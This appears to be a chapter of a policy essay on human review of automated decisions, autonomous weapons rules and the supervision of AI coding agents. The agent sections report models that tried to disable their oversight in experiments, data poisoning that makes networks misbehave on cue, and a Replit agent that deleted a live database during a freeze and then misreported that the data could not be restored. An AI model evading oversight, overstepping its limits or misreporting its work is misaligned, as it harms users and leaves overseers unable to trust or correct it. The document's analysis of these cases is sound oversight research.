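People clearly did better with help from an AI system, but the two together usually did worse than the better of them alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone classified 73 per cent correctly, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent, because people overruled the AI in cases where it was right. In another, on recognising birds, people were more accurate than the AI (81 against 73 per cent), and the two together did best, at 90 per cent. People who are good at a task seem better at telling when to trust the AI.

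The relevant comparison for a law that requires human review is between the machine with a reviewer and the machine alone. The results suggest that review makes decisions more accurate when the reviewer is better at the task than the machine, and less accurate when the machine is better. AI systems have improved greatly since 2023, so cases where the machine is better have probably become more common. Many of the experiments used short tasks and participants with no professional experience, which limits what they show about official decisions. Accuracy is also only one purpose of review. A reviewer who is slightly less accurate than the program may still be worth having if people can argue their case to her.

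More recently, Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025) asked 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy to make lending or hiring decisions with AI advice. Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This is strong evidence against relying on an ordinary employee to protect an applicant like OQ.

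Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2025) analysed a trial in which a Wisconsin judge received a computer's risk assessment in randomly selected cases. The assessments did not noticeably improve the judge's bail decisions, but replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made the decisions worse.

### Two radiologists, or one with AI

Human review has worked much better in breast cancer screening. In January 2026, Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Half the women had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each set of X-ray images. For the other half, software first rated the risk of cancer, then one radiologist read most of the images and two read those with the highest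 risk. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of the cancers, against 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and did not cause more false alarms. The remaining cancers, which came to light between screenings, were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but chance could explain that difference. Earlier results showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

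The trial is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues, who also found a clear gain when they compared people using AI with people alone. Because no group of women had their images read by AI alone, the trial cannot show whether the radiologists made the software's results better or worse. It does show that a system can be safer with less human work if the software directs people's attention to the cases that need it.

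The radiologists also had advantages that a bank employee often lacks. They had years of training and could examine the image itself, whereas an employee who receives only a credit score has nothing to check it against. Radiologists also learn about some of their mistakes, because a missed cancer usually shows up later, but a bank never finds out whether a person it refused would have repaid.

Even experts may lose skill, as Bainbridge warned. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods without random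 assignment, so other changes may have contributed.

### Reviewers who only sign

In 2023 the court of appeal in Amsterdam found that Article 22 applied to Uber's decisions to block several drivers from its app, because human involvement had been little more than symbolic. Uber's software had detected signs of fraud, and the company argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. But Uber had not shown what the employees had considered or how qualified they were, and none of them had spoken to the drivers.

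A reviewer can change an outcome only if she has information beyond the machine's recommendation, enough time to study it, and permission to disagree without defending herself each time. Time is the most expensive of these. A lender with 1,000 applications a day needs about 21 full-time employees to spend ten minutes on each. At 30 seconds each, one person can almost handle them all, but she will have time to do little more than read the score and click. People who approve the actions of software agents tire of reviewing them, too.

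Regulators could count how often reviewers overrule the machine, but a low count may mean either that the reviewers are inattentive or that the system is very accurate. A better test is to plant cases with known errors and see how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this with baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. A bank could insert applications in which the income is obviously wrong, and regulators could ask for the results.

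## Human judgment over autonomous weapons

Armed forces already use weapons that can choose and attack targets without a person approving each shot. Since 1980, US warships have carried Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect an incoming missile and open fire by itself. The main American rule on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. (The Trump administration has called the department the Department of War since 2025.) Unlike the European rule on automated decisions, the directive does not require a person to make the decision to attack.

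### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's current policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to give commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association points out that the 2023 revision again left this phrase unexplained, which Human Rights Watch (2023) called a missed opportunity. The think tank CNAS (2023) notes that changing the phrase would have been significant because it has been central to the American position at the United Nations.

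The wording is vague for a practical reason. Intercepting a missile leaves less time for thought than bombing a building, so a single fixed requirement would suit one of these tasks badly. But the wording also lets a commander exercise all the required judgment hours before an attack, by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on.

Other parts of the directive are more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask for further instructions. This limit resembles the operational design domain of a self-driving car. The department must also train the operators, have lawyers review the weapon and test it against opponents who try to deceive it.

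The directive classes weapons by who selects the target.

| Class | Who selects the target | What the operator can do once the weapon is active |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Rely on the weapon to attack only the selected targets |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable |
| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | Possibly nothing |

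Suppose an operator finds a column of enemy tanks on a video feed and sends a drone to attack it. The drone is semi-autonomous even if it tracks the tanks, decides when to fire and steers itself to the target, because the operator chose that particular column. If the operator instead tells the drone to destroy any tank of a certain model within 20 kilometres, the drone is autonomous. It could fly and aim the same way in both cases, but the directive treats a particular formation, and not a type of tank, as a target group that a person can select.

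An autonomous weapon generally needs approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and again before the armed forces field it. A substantial change to its algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets requires a new review.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided they fire only at objects, not people. The directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. The directive therefore sets up a demanding approval process but bans no class of autonomous weapon, and the department enforces it on itself.

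The department does not appear to have revised the directive in 2025 or 2026. In July 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still argued for updating the directive's definitions.

### Judgment or control

Many campaigners and governments prefer the standard of "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 put forward in 2013. Under this standard, a person must know enough about the target and its surroundings to judge each attack, be able to intervene in time, and answer for the result. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the standard more exact in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) by setting two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, including moral ones, and at least one person must both understand what it can do and accept responsibility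 for it. A drone that attacks an ambulance because the vehicle has the outline of an army lorry fails to respond to a reason that should have stopped it.

American officials have objected that human control is the wrong measure. A homing missile may carry out a commander's intention better than one steered by hand, even though a person has less control over its flight. This is a fair point about steering, but it does not settle whether a person should have to choose the target.

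The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) avoids part of this dispute by listing what states should forbid. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes prohibiting weapons whose effects are unpredictable and weapons that target people directly. It would allow other autonomous weapons but restrict their types of target and the area, duration, circumstances and scale of their use. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants similar prohibitions. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that his version covers weapons that target people "by design or in practice", so a maker could not avoid the ban by saying that a weapon was meant for vehicles.

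A rule that a weapon may attack only tanks, inside a marked area, for up to two hours is much easier to apply than one that requires "appropriate" judgment or "meaningful" control. Predictability is harder to regulate than targets, area or time, because states would still have to agree on how much unpredictability is too much.

### Responsibility, the laws of war and escalation

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed if a truly autonomous weapon committed a war crime, because its programmers could not foresee what it would do, its commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Defenders of such weapons reply that the commander who deploys one remains responsible. The directive requires anyone who authorises or operates one to follow the laws of war. The defenders' reply is stronger when the commander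 can better foresee what the weapon will do, which is a good argument for the ICRC's limits on area and duration. An officer who releases a weapon for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea can predict its targets far better than one who releases it over a city for a week.

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and not to attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch considers human judgment essential for complying with these rules. Software may recognise a tank reliably and still miss that its crew is surrendering, and no formula determines how much harm to civilians is excessive.

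Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer warned in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that opposing weapons could also start a conflict by reacting to each other faster than people can step in. They compared this to the sudden stock market crashes that trading programs have caused. An exchange can halt trading and cancel mistaken trades, whereas a missile strike can't be undone. The argument is speculative because no such conflict has happened. The danger it describes doesn't require either side's weapon to malfunction, so better testing of each weapon alone would not remove it.

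### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, an American air defence system, destroyed two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, although people were supervising it. It uses radar to detect aircraft and missiles, classifies them and recommends which to shoot down. Its crew can approve each launch or switch the system to an automatic mode.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning to its base and classified it as a radar-homing missile. The crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification transponder was probably not working. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of other air traffic. They had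 about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, describes the other shootdown in his book *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered launchers to stay on standby so that they could not fire without a further step. On 2 April a battery's radar falsely showed an incoming ballistic missile. An officer at its headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, without meaning to authorise a shot, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

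Human supervision helped commanders notice the problem and change their procedures within days, but it did not stop either launch. People approved the shot that killed the Tornado's crew, so it would have met a simple rule that a human must decide. The Patriot crew had little information to check the machine's answer against. In the Navy pilot's case, the safeguard failed because it depended on everyone knowing which mode the battery was in.

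Patriot also destroyed nine ballistic missiles in that war, so it probably saved lives. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board concluded in 2005 that the system operated too automatically and recommended more human control. Under the current directive, a Patriot battery defending a base would probably still not need senior review, because it is a supervised defensive system.

### Speed, errors and inspection

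Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, argued in 2015 that forces under attack at machine speed need machines to protect them. At sea, for example, a missile flying just above the waves appears over a ship's horizon about 27 kilometres away. If it travels at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, the crew has 90 seconds to respond. At three times the speed of sound, the crew has less than 30 seconds. If ten of these faster missiles arrive together, an operator who had to approve each shot would have under 3 seconds per missile. A rule requiring such approval would leave the ship almost undefended. However, the argument applies mainly to defence against other weapons, and does little to justify a machine that hunts people or vehicles over several hours.

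The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. A robot does not act from fear or revenge, and because it can be sacrificed, it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. The ICRC replies that makers of new weapons often promise greater precision, but that today's most technologically advanced conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This shows that precise weapons do not guarantee restraint, but not that people with the same weapons and orders would have done less harm.

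Arkin's claim is hard to test because mistaken attacks, unlike self-driving car crashes, rarely appear in public records, and often nobody establishes whether a person killed was a civilian. A military that wanted to base decisions to give its weapons more autonomy on evidence would first have to collect and publish far better evidence than it does now.

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, opposed a ban in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They expected autonomy to grow in small steps, with no clear point at which a weapon becomes autonomous, and doubted that anyone could enforce a treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ only in a line of software that requires an operator to confirm the target, and the owner could remove that line after the inspectors left.

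Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed a partial solution in 2013. Armies would keep tamper-proof records of each attack, including the operator's command, and show selected records to inspectors if another state suspected a violation. This could work for a remotely operated weapon, which produces such records anyway. But states would have to reveal sensitive details of real operations, and those with the most to hide would be the least willing to do so. The ICRC's limits on area and duration are also hard to verify, because usually only the weapon's owner knows which limits it programmed.

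### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has made it much harder to keep a human in control of a weapon. Both armies use large numbers of small explosive drones that pilots steer by video. As a drone descends towards its target, hills and buildings weaken the radio signal, and jammers near the target may cut it. The pilot then loses control of the drone in the last few hundred metres.

Engineers have responded with software that completes the attack. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and the drone tracks it and steers itself the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation can raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80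 per cent. An army that needed 50 to 100 drones to hit ten targets would then need about 14, an advantage few commanders fighting for survival would give up.

A drone of this kind remains semi-autonomous under the American directive because a person selected the vehicle. But the pilot can no longer call off the attack if a civilian car drives into its path. Jamming also creates pressure to automate more than the final approach. If it cuts the link before the drone reaches the battlefield, the owner can either waste the drone or let it look for a target by itself. The directive would require the drone to break off or ask for instructions, and it can't ask without a link, so it would be wasted.

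Russia and Ukraine also counter jamming with drones that unroll a thin optical fibre behind them and send video and commands through it. Jammers cannot affect the cable, so the pilot stays in control until impact. The fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag on trees, but it shows that engineers can overcome jamming, one source of the pressure for autonomy, without taking control away from the pilot. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armies in some conflicts have used armed drones that choose their own targets, but not widely.

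### A limit set by the supplier

In 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, tried to impose a limit of its own. It had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February.

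Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models were not reliable enough, but he accepted that such weapons might later prove necessary for defence. The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should determine how the armed forces use what they buy. This argument has some merit, since the public did not elect Anthropic's managers. But a company that knows its product is unfit for a task has good reason not to sell it for that task.

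On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the government's wider campaign against the company, which included telling military contractors not to do business with it. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

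On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law treated "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk. Lin's ruling remained in effect. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thought in November that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

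Whatever the courts finally decide, Anthropic's limit applied only to its own models. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days of Anthropic's refusal. A clause that OpenAI published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require human control of every attack, and the department can rewrite it, so the clause leaves the department much of the power to set the limit. A supplier's limit would be stronger if every leading supplier insisted on the same one, but the punishment of Anthropic gave the others a reason not to.

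### The agreement in Geneva

An international rule would apply to governments no matter which supplier they used. States have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

In August 2026 the ICRC judged that a draft by the convention's expert group was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. But in September the expert group adopted a much weaker report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account from Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed that a conference in Geneva in November start formal negotiations. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules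 within two years* (The News International, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

According to Løvold, the other states gradually weakened their proposal overnight to win over Russia and the United States. They replaced a "protocol", which would be binding, with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". On the morning of 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

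The agreement does not settle whether the instrument will be binding or what it will prohibit. Russia's delegates reportedly said that they had no instructions to accept any negotiations. According to ABC News, both Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop such weapons, and Løvold writes that the United States helped to weaken the text. Either country can still veto the result. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", but it is significant only compared with the previous talks, which had produced no mandate for new rules in more than ten years.

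Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the bans on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The ICRC cites both treaties as successes, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. Limits on useful weapons also weaken when countries feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew from the landmine treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The ICRC's other example, the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, came before armies relied on them. Armies already rely on autonomous weapons for missile defence, but perhaps not yet for attacks on people.

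### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China have agreed on one narrower limit. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty and provides for no inspections. Neither government gave up much by agreeing, because neither wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war and each would be among the first victims if one did. They therefore had far less reason to cheat than they would under a limit on small drones.

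The statement covers the decision to launch but not the automated systems that inform it. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. Unlike the Patriot crew, he had independent information to check the machine against. If AI systems came to supply both the warning and the evidence used to check it, a president could keep full control of the decision and still have no way to tell that the warning was false.

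## Software agents and human approval

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a database. Recent agents rely on language models, and much of their work is programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through the company's interface for outside developers. A coding agent reads and edits a project's files and runs commands on the user's computer. The most familiar limit on such an agent is the permission prompt, which lets the user approve or refuse a command before the agent runs it. Requiring such approval is level 5 on the 1978 scale for undersea vehicles.

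### Grading agents by what the model controls

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by how much of a program the AI model controls. All four authors work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hypothetical examples below apply each level to an online shop's customer service.

| Level | What the model decides | Example |
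|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises a customer's email for an employee |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes | Sends the email to the refunds team or the delivery team |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what details | Selects the refund function and fills in the order number and amount |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Looks up the order, checks the delivery, pays the refund and writes to the customer |
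| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, and what new code to write and run | Writes and runs a program that finds other customers with the same problem |

Up to the fourth level, the model can use only the functions that a developer has supplied. A shop that never wants its agent to refund more than £100 can write the refund function so that it rejects larger amounts. At the fifth level, the model may be able to write a function that lacks this restriction.

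### Grading agents by what the user does

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. It illustrates all five with the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release.

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises documents on request |
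| 2 | Collaborator | The two share a plan and divide the tasks, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user about priorities and sources |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone, but stops when it needs a password or approval for an important action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent writes the whole report, and the user can only read its log or switch it off |

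In mid-2025 they placed Microsoft Copilot at level 1, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4.

The same agent can be at the top of one scale but not the other. A coding agent that writes and runs its own code, but asks for approval before every command, is at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale and well below the top of Feng and colleagues'. An agent that sends meeting reminders all year without supervision, using only functions its developer wrote, is at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale but not Mitchell and colleagues'. Anyone writing a rule about "fully autonomous agents" would therefore have to specify whether it restricts the code an agent may write or the time it may spend unsupervised.

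### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has and do not have to increase it as the agent becomes more capable. In their example, the model, tools, computer and request stay the same at all five levels of autonomy, and only the user's role changes.

A developer can always make a capable agent stop and ask for approval, but removing the approval prompts from a weak agent mostly produces bad work, so capability still determines how much autonomy is worth having. As models improve, each prompt delays more work that the agent could have done correctly, which gives users more reason to turn the prompts off.

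To make the choice binding, Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and working environment. The developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit testing organisation, a working copy of the agent and evidence that it stays at or below that level. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer gave the agent a new tool, such as one that can change a database, the certificate would need renewal. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes a related scheme for agents that trade and sign contracts. An agent's permissions would shrink as its last audit got older.

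The test that Feng and colleagues suggest for assigning autonomy levels is flawed because it also measures capability. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it does not succeed often enough, a user gives it approvals, then advice, then more direct help, until it reaches the required success rate. The less help it needs, the higher its level. An agent that never asks permission and often fails would need a lot of help to pass, so it would get a low level even though nothing restrains it. An agent could also move up a level because its developer installed a better model, even if its permissions stayed the same. To check a limit on autonomy, testers would do better to record every action the agent takes without asking, including on tasks it fails.

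Certificates also describe an agent as the developer submitted it. If users can turn off the prompts, the certificate is weak evidence of how the agent will run on their computers.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed agent products, marketing material and research, and considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They accept that some benefits grow, because an agent that needs less guidance can take over more work. But users also hand over more data and control. An error at one step can carry through to every later step, and actions that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination.

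Mitchell and colleagues object to the highest level of autonomy because an agent free to write and run any code could override the controls that people have placed on it. Below that level, developers can contain a security problem by restricting the functions they supply, for instance by blocking contact with outside parties. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify losing this protection, so they want developers to build only systems that people retain some control over. They would apply the same limit to artificial general intelligence if anyone builds it.

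Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reach almost the same conclusion but define full autonomy differently. They distinguish systems that pursue objectives people have set, systems that also adapt to changes around them, and systems that develop their own objectives. They call a system fully autonomous if it develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight.

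Three of their 12 arguments bear most directly on whether an agent needs an outside check. One is that AI systems may evade control. In experiments they cite, leading models that had been strongly pushed towards a goal tried to disable the mechanisms that oversaw them. Another is that a model's written reasoning may leave out what actually led to its answer, so a supervisor who reads it can miss a problem. The third is that attackers can corrupt a model's training data. Researchers have used fewer than 50 corrupted examples to make neural networks misbehave on cue while otherwise performing normally.

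Some of the other arguments are weaker. Bias and job losses can occur with systems that have little autonomy. Adewumi and colleagues also point out that reported AI incidents rose from under 100 to over 600 after ChatGPT's release, but by then far more people were using AI and journalists were paying more attention.

Adewumi and colleagues also try to rebut six counterarguments. The hardest for them to answer is that human involvement slows progress that could benefit everyone. They reply that people removed from the work would be left redundant and without a sense of value. That is a real loss, but they do not show that it outweighs, say, an earlier cure for a disease. Another counterargument is that companies already have safety measures, such as extensive testing by outside experts. Adewumi and colleagues reply that these measures do not guarantee safety. Human oversight does not guarantee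 it either, so it is more useful to compare which harmful actions each method misses.

They also consider the view that full autonomy is impossible because a rational system would never change its final goal, since doing so would defeat that goal. They reply that the ability to reconsider one's goals is a sign of intelligence, and that models have already departed from their assigned goals in tests. If the sceptics are right, a ban on full autonomy in this sense would sacrifice no benefits, but it would not address a system that pursues a badly chosen goal from the start.

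### Whether risk rises with every level

The claim that risk rises with autonomy is based on Mitchell and colleagues' judgement of the literature, not on a count of accidents at each level. It does not appear to hold across different tasks in Anthropic's data. The company had its Claude model rate almost a million agent actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then averaged the scores for similar actions. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy but only 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These ratings are rough, but the contrast makes sense because the harm an agent can do depends heavily on what it can access. Feng and colleagues likewise think careful work on their highest level of autonomy may be justified inside a closed simulation.

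The claim is more plausible for a single agent doing a single task. If its tools stay the same and people supervise it less, they should catch fewer of its mistakes in time, assuming they were catching some before.

Mitchell and colleagues say that full autonomy has no clear benefit, but their appendix lists the complete automation of complex processes as a benefit of the highest level of autonomy. It would be more defensible to say that the extra benefit is too small to justify the extra risk. Whether that is true depends on the task, and a general ban would ignore differences between tasks.

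Their definition of full autonomy also causes problems. In their table of levels, an agent is fully autonomous if the model creates and runs new code. Coding agents do this routinely, so the table would class products that many programmers use as fully autonomous, which they say nobody should develop, even when a person approves each command. Elsewhere they describe full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints". This wording would exclude a coding agent that works within enforced permissions, but a regulator would then have to decide which constraints are strict enough. Adewumi and colleagues' definition is too narrow, because it covers only systems that develop their own objectives. A user normally tells a coding agent what to build, so their ban would not apply to it, however long it ran unsupervised.

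### How people supervise coding agents

According to Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code, its coding agent, the median uninterrupted stretch of work lasts about 45 seconds. The longest stretches have grown, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was gradual and did not jump when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users were granting the agent more autonomy as well as getting a more capable one.

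Experienced users grant agents more autonomy. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its stretches of work instead of 5. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Alternatively, as Anthropic also notes, they may have given the agent harder tasks that needed more correction.

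The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. As with robots that ask for help, this works only if the agent detects that something is wrong.

Anthropic argues from these findings that governments should not require human approval of every action, because this would cause delays without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the agent and gains when people use it for longer, but its later evidence on how people handle permission prompts is hard to dismiss.

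### Approving without reading

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably safe, so this figure alone does not show that users are careless. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. A plan is a single document about what the user wants, while prompts arrive by the dozen and interrupt the user.

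To find out whether people read approval prompts, Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. They worked on a coding task in a test environment, without knowing which part of their behaviour the study measured. At some point in each session, one prompt's text changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. People refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Bainbridge had described the same loss of attention among people who monitor industrial plants.

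People may be more careful with their own work than the testers were, because the testers had no projects of their own to lose. But Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands of a certain type, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

In August 2026 Anthropic made automated approval the default for new sessions on most of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. An automated check reviews each action, allows routine ones and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. If the agent is blocked repeatedly, the system goes back to asking the user for approval. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode.

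The automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline during a session. The human testers refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, or about 5 per cent. Having a person approve every command as well would therefore have added very little in this experiment.

Results from real use are similar but less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with automated approval. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may also have differed in their projects or experience. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

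With automated approval, a machine decides whether to approve the agent's actions, and the person becomes more of an observer. Anthropic says that users on its business plans who adopted it complete about 25 per cent more code changes. Gains like this create pressure to loosen other limits on autonomy too, but here the looser arrangement may also be safer, because human approval was hardly working.

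### The deleted database

An AI agent can break a limit that exists only as an instruction. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent made by the software company Replit. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent was not to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and recovered it.

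Lemkin wrote on SaaStr that he had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. He identified the main cause as the agent's direct access to the live database while it was developing the application. He had not realised that the test and live versions shared one database. The freeze was an instruction that the agent was still able to break, whereas a permission prompt or a locked database would have stopped the command whatever the agent's model produced.

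Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation between the development and live databases, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code. According to the company's current documentation, the databases are now separate. The agent can edit the development database, and a published application gets its own live database.

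When a user publishes a new version, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the live one, including deleted columns and tables. A mistake by the agent can therefore still reach customers' data, but only after a person decides to publish. Users publish much less often than they answer permission prompts, so they have a better chance of checking each decision properly.

Separating the agent from live data inconveniences users little, because an agent rarely needs that data to write an application. Unlike an approval prompt, the separation also works when the user isn't paying attention. Its weakness is that somebody has to foresee which access will be dangerous, and Lemkin found that out only from the accident.

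### What approval catches and misses

A rough calculation shows how much depends on which actions need approval. Suppose a programmer uses an agent for four hours a day, which matches the average of 20 hours a week that Anthropic reports for Claude Code. Assume that the agent takes 50 actions an hour, or 200 a day, and that one action in 1,000 is harmful. Over 100 working days it takes 20,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. Assume also that 5 of these are irreversible and that the programmer can undo the other 15.

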